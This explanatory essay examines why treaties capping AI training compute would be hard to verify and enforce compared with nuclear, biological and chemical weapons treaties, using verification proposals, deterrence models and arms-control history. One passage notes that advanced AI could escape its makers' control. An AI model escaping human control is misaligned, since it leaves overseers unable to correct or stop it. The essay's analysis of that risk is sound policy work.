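# Why treaties limiting AI computing power are hard to enforce, compared with biological and nuclear weapons treaties

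## What a compute treaty would limit, and what the weapons treaties limit

Under a compute treaty, states would declare, limit or forbid the use of very large amounts of computing power ("compute") to build artificial intelligence. No such treaty exists. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an early one in 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, and other researchers have since drafted their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical options, found that the international proposals were still conceptual or in early negotiation. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026).

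Many of the proposals borrow from arms control. Belfield, for example, proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). A common objection is that computing is harder to monitor than weapons, that AI offers too large an advantage to give up, and that states accepted limits on biological and nuclear weapons because they had weaker reasons to want more of them.

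### Why regulate compute

Developers produce an AI model by training it, using a computer to adjust the billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a body of data. The whole computation is called a training run. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. Both depend on AI chips, processors built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. One chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. Nvidia's H100, the 2022 chip that researchers use as a standard for comparison, cost $34,000 at launch, and a leading AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

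Hardware on that scale is hard to overlook. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego draws on average.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five reasons to focus verification on compute. Advanced AI requires it, and large installations are detectable. Compute is excludable, meaning that one party can deny it to another, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. It is also easy to quantify, and few companies make or own it. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and on fast memory from three suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies hold about 71% of the world's AI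 compute.

Advocates of compute treaties worry about what AI systems can do. They use compute as a proxy for that, though it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say they would rather tie an agreement to evidence that a system is safe, but they use the size of the training run because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to specify such a rule.

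### Measuring a training run

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of the kind of number these chips handle. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. These two measures are easy to confuse, and some proposals limit both.

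The size of a run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Take 10,000 H100s running for 90 days. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI uses a top speed for the H100 of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in the coarse 8-bit arithmetic common in AI. Assume a utilisation of one half. Then:

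10,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.5 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The cluster in the example would have needed about 19 months to complete it.

A compute threshold is a point on this scale above which a developer must declare a training run, admit inspectors or stop. Domestic law already has such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. There is no agreed number for treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals and found four that name a total above which training is forbidden. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The example cluster would cross the lowest of these thresholds in 28 hours, the middle one in 12 days and the highest in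 a little over three years. It therefore means little to say that a compute threshold is or isn't enforceable without specifying the number.

### Four kinds of agreement

The mildest proposal is an agreement to give warning. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a version in which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set size and let the other monitor it, but neither has to stop. This would reduce surprise, though Daley thinks such a deal is plausible only while neither side expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. The UN board describes a similar arrangement in which developers notify a government or an international body, and the companies that rent out compute check the notification before granting access.

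A cap on run size goes further and forbids runs above the threshold. It slows AI progress but doesn't stop it. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving the models developers can train under the cap.

Limits on chip stocks apply however the chips are used. Of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, two include caps on chip production and two limit processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. Those speeds equal roughly 5,000 and 50,000 H100 chips running at their 8-bit speed. If two states stopped large training runs but kept buying chips, then with each month that passed, a cheat would need less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, and the other side would have less time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect, and in one worked example cooperation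 can be sustained only through month 18.9.

A full halt would combine these limits and add others. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which took about four times the permitted amount. No one could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. By the arithmetic above, 16 H100s at half of top speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only a week to reach 10^22. The draft also restricts research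 into better algorithms, which would let developers do more with less compute.

### Agreeing, verifying and enforcing

States may be unable to check whether a rule they agreed on is being followed, or to act on a breach they find. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Enforcement means whatever others do to deter, stop or punish a violation.

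Verifying a compute treaty requires finding the chips and establishing what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology way to begin, in which inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. The operator then keeps records of what the chips have computed, and inspectors check them, for instance by re-running a sample of the work. If the accurate entries account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run. This method does not cover undeclared chips, so a treaty also needs a way to track new chips from the factory and to search for hidden ones.

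Enforcement has received much less attention than detection. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response open. Scher and colleagues propose escalating responses, from diplomacy and economic sanctions to action that disrupts the offending project, partly because detection doesn't help against a state that breaks the rules openly. Finke assumes weaker enforcement, in which a great power that cheats mainly loses reputation. Enforcement also depends on when a violation is detected. A forbidden missile silo spotted by satellite will still be there next year. A trained model is a file, and Daley notes that a regime that finds the training run only after someone has copied the result provides information but no warning.

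### What the weapons treaties forbid

People who compare AI with "the nuclear treaty" or "the bioweapons ban" are comparing it with several quite different bargains.

| Treaty | What it forbids | Who must comply | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for states without them; passing them on, for states that have them | 191 parties, of which five keep nuclear weapons | Yes, from the IAEA, chiefly in states without nuclear weapons |
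| Nuclear test bans (1963 and 1996) | 1963: explosions in the air, in space and under water. 1996: all nuclear explosions | States that join; the 1996 treaty is not in force | 1963: none. 1996: a worldwide sensor network, with on-site inspection only once in force |
| US-Russian arms limits (from 1972) | Missiles, launchers or warheads above set numbers, and a few whole classes of missile | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | None at first; from 1987, each side's own inspectors under some treaties |
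| Biological Weapons Convention, or BWC (1972) | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | All parties alike | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, or CWC (1993) | Developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons | All parties alike | Yes, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |

Only the BWC and the CWC ban an entire kind of weapon for every member. The test bans prohibit nuclear testing but leave the arsenals in place, and the US-Russian treaties mostly set ceilings. The NPT is nearly universal, with 191 parties according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, with a duty to negotiate disarmament, while the rest forgo them in return for access to civilian nuclear power. A cap on the size of AI training runs therefore most resembles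 the US-Russian ceilings, while a full halt would be closer to the BWC, with the added difficulty that the banned activity has large commercial uses.

The treaties differ in their inspectors as well as their rules. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) criticises writers on AI for conflating two nuclear practices. IAEA inspectors check whether anyone in a country has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. Arms control verification lets rivals judge whether the other side's weapons stay within agreed limits, using methods that range from resident inspectors at a missile factory to remote sensors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that the choice of inspectors varies with the number of parties. Two-party treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time,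 while treaties among many states rely on an institution's inspectors in nearly half of cases. These institutions are small for the work they do. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and the IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

### The objection as three claims

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point to differences such as AI's breadth of use, the difficulty of detecting it, the role of private companies, disagreement about the dangers and the speed of change. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That seems right, but it requires examining the objection's three claims separately, because they call for different evidence.

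In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that compute is harder to monitor because AI has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, they say, and smugglers already move those. Chips are also dual-use, meaning they can serve both permitted and forbidden ends. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues put it, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector who looks closely enough to tell these uses apart may learn secrets that a rival could exploit, a difficulty known as the transparency-security trade-off.

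Whether limits on compute are harder to enforce depends on which weapons treaty they are compared with. Daley places compute between missile silos, which are large and fixed, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. If that is correct, compute limits may be harder to enforce than the US-Russian treaties but not harder than the BWC, which states signed without any provision for inspectors. Some advocates of a slowdown also argue that monitoring doesn't need new technology, and would give auditors wide access to the main AI companies.

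**AI offers a larger advantage.** The critics' arguments conflict on this point. Horowitz and Kahn hold that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value, because even a crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises by degrees. Taken alone, that would make a modest limit on AI easier to accept than giving up nuclear weapons. They allow that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, though they regard the idea as unproven. Daley treats the same possibility as the main threat to any deal, since some nuclear agreements rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, and a state that expects a monopoly has little reason to accept either. AI also has greater civilian value, with uses across the whole economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

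**States had weaker incentives to keep the banned weapons.** As the table shows, the five nuclear powers in the NPT did not give up their weapons, so their signatures do not support this claim. Finke offers a different explanation, that governments accepted limits and inspectors out of fear. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and Finke argues that such beliefs led states to admit IAEA inspectors they would otherwise have seen as costly and intrusive. If fear was the reason, strong incentives to build AI would not by themselves rule out a treaty, and much would depend on whether governments come to see AI as a comparable danger.

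## Theory: when states can agree to restraint and keep to it

A state that has signed a limit on compute will decide whether to cheat based on what it would gain, what it would lose if caught, and how likely it is to be caught. The objection to compute treaties is largely a claim about these three quantities. A simple model shows how they trade off and when better inspection stops helping.

### A model of cheating

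Let G be the gain from undetected cheating, L the loss if others detect it, and p the chance that they do. G and L are both measured against what the state gets by complying, so compliance counts as zero. A state that cheats can expect, on average:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

The treaty deters cheating when this is zero or less, which rearranges to:

p ≥ G / (G + L)

Only the ratio of G to L matters, so the numbers here are illustrative. If L is 10 and G is 1, a detection rate of about 9% is enough. If G is 50, the required rate rises to about 83%. Heavier penalties lower it. With G still at 50, raising L from 10 to 50 reduces the required rate to 50%. How large G is for AI is a disputed empirical question.

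L includes both sanctions and the treaty benefits a state loses when it is caught cheating, above all the other side's restraint. p is the chance that the whole verification system detects a violation, and it may be much lower than the chance for the system's best component. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts it at roughly the chance for the weakest part, because a rational cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden training runs in declared data centres but only 30% of those in hidden ones. Then p is about 30%, and if L is 10, that is enough to deter a state that would gain 4 by cheating but not one that would gain 5.

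Partial checks can still achieve a lot. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a cheat who slips altered chips into the supply of AI chips with built-in monitors. If inspectors tested one finished chip in a thousand, chosen at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips. Arms control has never required certainty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) quotes the US Secretary of State George Shultz, who said of a 1987 missile treaty that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but that its provisions did the job.

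Gan's model of a pause between two AI powers uses the same arithmetic. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't respond to in time, and 1.0 from an open race, which follows if the rival does respond in time. G is therefore 0.7 and L is 1.5, so the formula gives a required detection rate of 32%, the figure Gan reports.

Gan then accounts for timing, since evidence of cheating turns up at random and helps only if it arrives while the other side can still respond. If that window lasts twelve months, monitoring that would take 31 months on average to find evidence is enough for deterrence. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Deterring a rational government also takes less monitoring than stopping one that cheats anyway, which would succeed 68% of the time at the level needed for deterrence. By Gan's formula,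 cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

### When the cheat keeps part of the gain

So far the model assumes that a state loses the whole gain once others catch it. Let it keep a share k instead. The condition becomes:

p ≥ G / ((1 − k) × G + L)

The table gives the detection rate needed when L is 10. These numbers are illustrative too.

| Share of the gain kept after detection (k) | Rate needed if G = 1 | Rate needed if G = 50 |
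|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 9.3% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | No rate is enough |

The share of the gain that a cheat keeps after being caught, k, matters much more when the temptation is large. With G at 50 and k at 0.5, the required probability of detection is 50/35, or 143%, which is impossible. Even if detection were certain, the cheat would keep 25, lose 10 and come out 15 ahead. However good the inspectors are, inspection can deter cheating only if L is at least as large as k × G.

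The share kept is probably low for a missile silo, which the owner can fill in under supervision. A trained model is harder to take back, so k depends on how long the lead lasts. If rivals could build an equally good model within six months, most of the advantage would fade and k would be modest. If the model speeds up work on its own successor enough to sustain the lead, k could approach 1. If AI does confer a lasting lead, it therefore makes a treaty harder to sustain by raising both G and k. Beyond a certain point, more inspectors add nothing, and the treaty needs either heavier penalties or a way to stop a training run before it finishes. Some drafts propose disrupting the offending project, which would lower k directly.

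In Gan's extreme case, two evenly matched rivals pause at the same capability, and any lead decides the contest. A secret advance then succeeds at once, and no finite amount of monitoring deters it. If a decisive lead instead requires as much progress as a developer normally makes in twelve months at full speed, cooperation can last until month 12.4 of the pause. If it requires six months' worth, cooperation can't begin. These timings depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. It takes fewer assumptions to conclude that restraint depends on the time between a detectable breach and a decisive advantage, and that the visible gap between the two countries is a poor guide to that time.

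### What the model leaves out

The model contains a single decision, but treaties run for years, and a government that expects to benefit every year has more to lose by wrecking the treaty. Suppose restraint is worth 2 a year to a state, and it values each year's benefit at 90% of the one before. All the years together are worth 20. Adding that to the earlier penalty raises L from 10 to 30, and the detection rate needed to deter a breach that would gain the state 50 falls from 83% to about 63%. The prospect of losing future benefits is one of the standard reasons why rivals cooperate. It no longer deters cheating if one successful breach would settle the rivalry for good, because the other side would have no later chance to punish the cheat.

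The model also assumes that a state that cheats successfully benefits from what it builds. Many supporters of compute limits think advanced AI could escape its makers' control, which would make cheating dangerous for the state that cheats. If a secret project carried a 10% chance of a disaster that the state would count as a loss of 400, the expected gain from cheating would fall from 50 to 10, and the required detection rate would fall from 83% to 50%. This effect depends on how much danger the government perceives, so a government that dismisses the risk will still act on the full gain of 50.

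Danger can also weaken enforcement. In Gan's model, the penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing again. With the risks from the scenario the model is based on, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leading country would then rather stay paused and lose its lead than race, so its threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. A penalty other than racing, such as sanctions, would avoid this problem if it were severe enough.

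The inequality also leaves out mistrust. If a government believes its rival will cheat whatever the incentives, its own restraint looks foolish. Gan notes that even where cooperation can be sustained, mutual racing is also a stable outcome. The inequality can therefore help identify treaties that could hold, but it doesn't predict whether states will sign them. Yet mistrust doesn't always prevent agreement. In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that upheaval in a rival's domestic politics can lead states that had expected deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. A War on the Rocks review of past agreements also found that arms control is possible when relations are tense.

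### The price of letting inspectors in

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the scarcity of arms control agreements to the transparency-security trade-off. If fear of secret cheating were the only obstacle, a state that meant to comply could let its rival inspect, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

In their model one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. The first decides how far to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in weapons. The second can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war. A deal spares both of them these costs, and they can divide the saving. Any deal has to respect two limits:

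- Access must be great enough to reassure the monitoring state, because cheating would probably come to light in time.
- Access must be small enough to be safe for the state that grants it, because the other side could not use what it learned to attack or out-arm it.

Two states cannot reach a deal if one needs more access for reassurance than the other can safely allow. For illustration, on a scale from 0 (no access) to 100 (inspectors everywhere), a state that needs 60 cannot reach a deal with a rival that can safely allow only 40, however skilled or well-meaning the negotiators are. The access needed for reassurance rises with the temptation to cheat and the speed of arming. It falls as a state gets better at watching from outside, and if satellites and spies suffice, the parties need no inspectors.

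Coe and Vaynman show that if access revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. The case above, in which no detection rate was enough, differs in what happens after cheating is discovered. Coe and Vaynman consider deals that both sides prefer to open competition, and monitoring that can be made good enough to return them to open competition the moment one of them cheats. A state that cheats therefore keeps nothing it could not have had by refusing to sign.

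A state that would gain 50, lose 10 and keep half the gain must be in a different position. Perhaps it would do better in an open race than under the treaty, so the terms are too poor for it to sign. Or perhaps detection comes so late that cheating gives it a head start. Negotiators can address poor terms by offering more, but late detection requires faster monitoring and a faster response. In Gan's example, if the compliant country needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation stops being possible after month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

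Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had no banned weapons left and had suspended its programmes by 1996. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the presidential palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, so full access would have helped the plotters. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the dispute contributed to the 2003 invasion.

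Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in plain view, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft and land forces would have needed inspectors, because states could convert civilian aircraft to military use and call up civilians. Britain refused inspections, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

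These limits can change, as they did during the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides later settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor at a production plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The sensor would miss some violations, but it provided enough assurance without revealing more than either side could accept, and they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

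These cases show that the trade-off can stop a deal, and the inspection records and internal documents make it hard to dismiss as an excuse. But the cases don't establish how often it is the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three periods account for about 40% of military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused. The Iraqi case also suggests that the safe level of access depends on the monitoring side's intentions as well as on technology, because inspectors were dangerous to Saddam Hussein when their most powerful sponsor wanted him gone.

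Inspecting compute could reveal more than the size of a training run. In a commercial data centre, an inspector might learn mainly trade secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that military and intelligence uses will be dramatically harder to verify, and finds that very few mechanisms could work for them. A treaty could exempt military and intelligence sites, but a state that wanted to cheat could then do its forbidden training runs there.

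### Where compute sits among other technologies

Nearly every military technology has some civilian use, yet states have limited many of these technologies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why they have limited some and not others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on how similar the military and civilian versions look, how far they share a path of development, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. *Integration* is how widely a technology is used within the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high.

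They applied these variables to 24 technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. The table adds compute, which was not one of the 24.

| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely integrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | Little | US-Soviet limits, at first without inspectors |
| Nuclear technology | Hardly, until a late stage | Little | Intrusive inspections that states could accept |
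| Warships | Yes | Widely | Limits that relied on intelligence instead of inspectors |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Widely | A ban without verification |
| AI chips and data centres | No, though large sites are visible | Widely | No treaty |

To agree on missile limits, states needed to know what a launch site was for as well as where it was. By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and the same pads. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos at separate sites and the space rockets had grown larger, so the two no longer looked alike. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change with removing the dual-use problem from the arms talks, while Coe and Vaynman give more weight to better satellites. Both changes probably helped, but sharper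 photographs alone would not have shown whether the Soviets meant to use a shared pad for missiles or space rockets.

Nuclear plants are the opposite case. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. They learn little there about the rest of a country's armed forces, because nuclear work is expensive and usually kept apart from everything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no concern about wider military secrets. Biotechnology has both problems, since civilian and military work are hard to tell apart and inspections could reveal wider military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and say it also includes drones, cyber weapons and, since 1970, space technology.

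By these definitions, compute belongs near biotechnology. An observer outside a data centre cannot tell whether its chips are doing civilian or military work, and switching between the two requires only new software. AI is also spreading through whole economies. Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors out of their data because they are components rather than weapons, but they expected most of the technologies they excluded to fall in the dead zone. They predicted "insurmountable challenges" for AI itself.

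That prediction concerns rules that separate military AI from civilian AI, but a compute threshold covers every run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. An inspector has to establish how much computation took place, not what the model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility from the interwar years. The powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. No one would then have had to tell a lorry from a troop carrier, but the powers would have lost the civilian value of motor transport. A compute treaty involves a milder version of this tradeoff, because forbidding more uses without distinction makes it easier to check but requires its members to give up more.

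Compute also has a physical presence that biological work lacks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. But research experiments take relatively few chips, so a ban on them would be much harder to verify than a ban on the largest training runs. Developers can also divide a run among several data centres, and inspectors must then determine whether separate computations belong to the same model. A high threshold therefore makes compute somewhat more like missiles on the first variable, but it does little about the second, because inspectors or their instruments still have to enter buildings that hold other people's secrets to count operations.

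The categories deserve some caution because only two of the 29 cases fall in the most favourable group and five in the dead zone, and because the same researchers proposed the theory and classified the cases. They treat the Biological Weapons Convention, the main exception to the rule that dead-zone agreements fail, as support for the theory because it can't be verified. That is fair if the question is whether states can agree on verification, but the Convention counts against the theory if the question is whether they can agree to a ban at all.

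### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Improved monitoring ought to help, since it raises p. Daley argues that with AI it can do the opposite. His example is the US-Chinese warning agreement, and he assumes from the outset that both sides could gain from it. The argument runs in a loop:

1. Each side fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. Restricted data leaves the other side unsure whether it is complying.
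3. Better analysis recovers some of the lost certainty, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data. A list of completed computations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are. The other side can also store the data and study it later with better AI.
4. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
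5. A higher standard calls for more access, which revives the fear of exposure.

Daley uses the attempt to ban all nuclear tests as a historical model. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt to accept. Opponents of a ban stressed that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern, an effect that was real but hard to exploit in practice. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

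The Iraqi and British cases support the beginning of the loop well, but some advocates of a slowdown doubt that it applies to AI companies. An AI Frontiers proposal for inspectors inside the laboratories argues that states can already steal most of what inspectors would see, through staff who change jobs, bribed insiders and hacking. If so, inspections would reveal little that other states can't already get. This is plausible for companies' research ideas, but less convincing for the location and capacity of the computers on which a country's intelligence services depend. A government that knows its secrets leak may also still object to handing them over daily.

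The third step matters more, and the record on it is mixed. A better instrument lowers both limits. Reassurance requires less access, because each visit or data feed reveals more about compliance, but less access is safe, because each also reveals more about everything else. In the illustrative case, reassurance required 60 and safety allowed 40. An instrument that lowers these to 30 and 35 makes a deal possible, while one that lowers them to 50 and 20 pushes it further away. Satellites and the missile-plant sensor had the first effect. Daley gives reasons to expect the second from AI but no measurements, so his argument shows that AI could make a deal harder to reach, not that it tends to.

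Part of that risk would exist without a treaty, because each government will use AI to study satellite images of the other and its electricity use, publications and job advertisements. A treaty adds only the risk from what its own data reveal when combined with these sources. Daley accepts that no treaty can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. He wants the treaty's channels to be "filterable", so that they separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected side can check what information left the building. No one yet knows whether engineers can achieve that against a hostile state.

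The fourth step describes real politics, but demands for proof can also fall. In the missile talks of the 1980s, American officials dropped their demand for unlimited access when they considered having Soviet inspectors in their own factories. Such reciprocity would restrain demands less in an agreement where one side had far more to hide. The 1963 talks ended in a narrower treaty that left out the activity hardest to verify. A compute agreement could likewise cover only the largest runs in declared data centres, though that would leave hidden ones to national intelligence.

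Daley expects his proposals only to slow the loop. Besides filterable channels, he suggests that both sides' experts test monitoring systems together before negotiating positions harden. Seismologists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban, but an AI version would have to work in short cycles and be open to revision.

### Dangerous weapons and strong verification

If governments designed verification according to risk, the most dangerous weapons would have the strictest inspections, and that would be encouraging for anyone who thinks advanced AI belongs among them. In September 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University published a test of this idea. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

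- the number of verification mechanisms
- the depth of access that inspectors get
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- provisions on national technical means, such as satellites

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0. Automatic inspection and coverage of phases each have a weight of 1.5, and the other two features have lower weights. Readers can adjust the weights in an interactive version and see how the ranking changes.

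Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, close to the Antarctic Treaty's 17.35, while the Open Skies treaty on observation flights scored 36.47, above the average for the high-risk group. Two US-Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, START I (58.69) and New START (56.84), scored highest, followed by the 1987 missile treaty (53.74) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82). Wan and colleagues conclude that danger explains only part of the pattern, and that political conditions explain the exceptions better. They attribute the highest scores to symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same incentive and ability to insist on inspections.

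Symmetry fits the three US-Russian treaties but not the Iran deal, in which inspectors examined one party's nuclear programme and the others offered relief from sanctions. Strong verification can evidently also come from a bargain between unequal parties, as long as the inspected party gets something it wants.

The study came out of a two-day research event, and its sample of 31 agreements is too small for a precise estimate. If scores within each group typically vary by 15 points and the treaties divide evenly between high and low risk, the margin of error on the gap would be about 11 points, so the true difference could be as small as 3 or as large as 25. The treaties also aren't independent, since START I and New START bound largely the same parties over the same kinds of weapon. Finally, the score measures what a treaty provides for on paper, which may differ from an inspector's chance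 of catching a cheat.

A larger problem is that the data include only agreements that states concluded. They leave out the missile freeze proposed in 1964 and the talks on anti-satellite weapons, which failed largely over verification. If dangerous weapons often lead to demands for inspection that no one can meet, a sample without those failures makes danger look more favourable to verification than it is.

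The comparison also cannot separate the effect of danger from the effects of other features the top-scoring treaties share. Three of the four were agreements between two powers about nuclear missiles, which are few, easy to count and have no commercial use. Wan and colleagues think AI is more likely to be subject to reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events than to deep access to models and training data. Like the missile agreements, a US-Chinese compute treaty would have two main parties and cover hardware that inspectors can count, but that hardware would number in the millions and most of it would be serving paying customers.

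## The historical record: biological and chemical weapons

Governments have banned biological and chemical weapons, even though their ingredients and equipment also serve ordinary industry. If governments did so only because the weapons had little military value, the bans offer little encouragement for limits on AI computing power. That explanation fits the United States' decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969 fairly well. It fits the Soviet Union badly, because Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and then enlarged their biological weapons programme. It only partly explains the ban on chemical weapons.

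### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

In the spring of 1969 the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the country's chemical and biological weapons programmes. It was the first in more than 15 years, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). Document summaries in the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Laird also wanted officials to stop using a single label for both kinds of weapon, because it lumped two separate programmes together. Once officials considered the two separately, the president could give up biological weapons and keep the chemical ones.

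On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and confine its research on them to defence. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* informed government departments that the country would also support a British draft of an international ban.

Nixon publicly argued that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) treats his words as typical of strategic thinking at the time. Commanders could not rely on a weapon that depended on the weather, took days to act and might infect their own troops.

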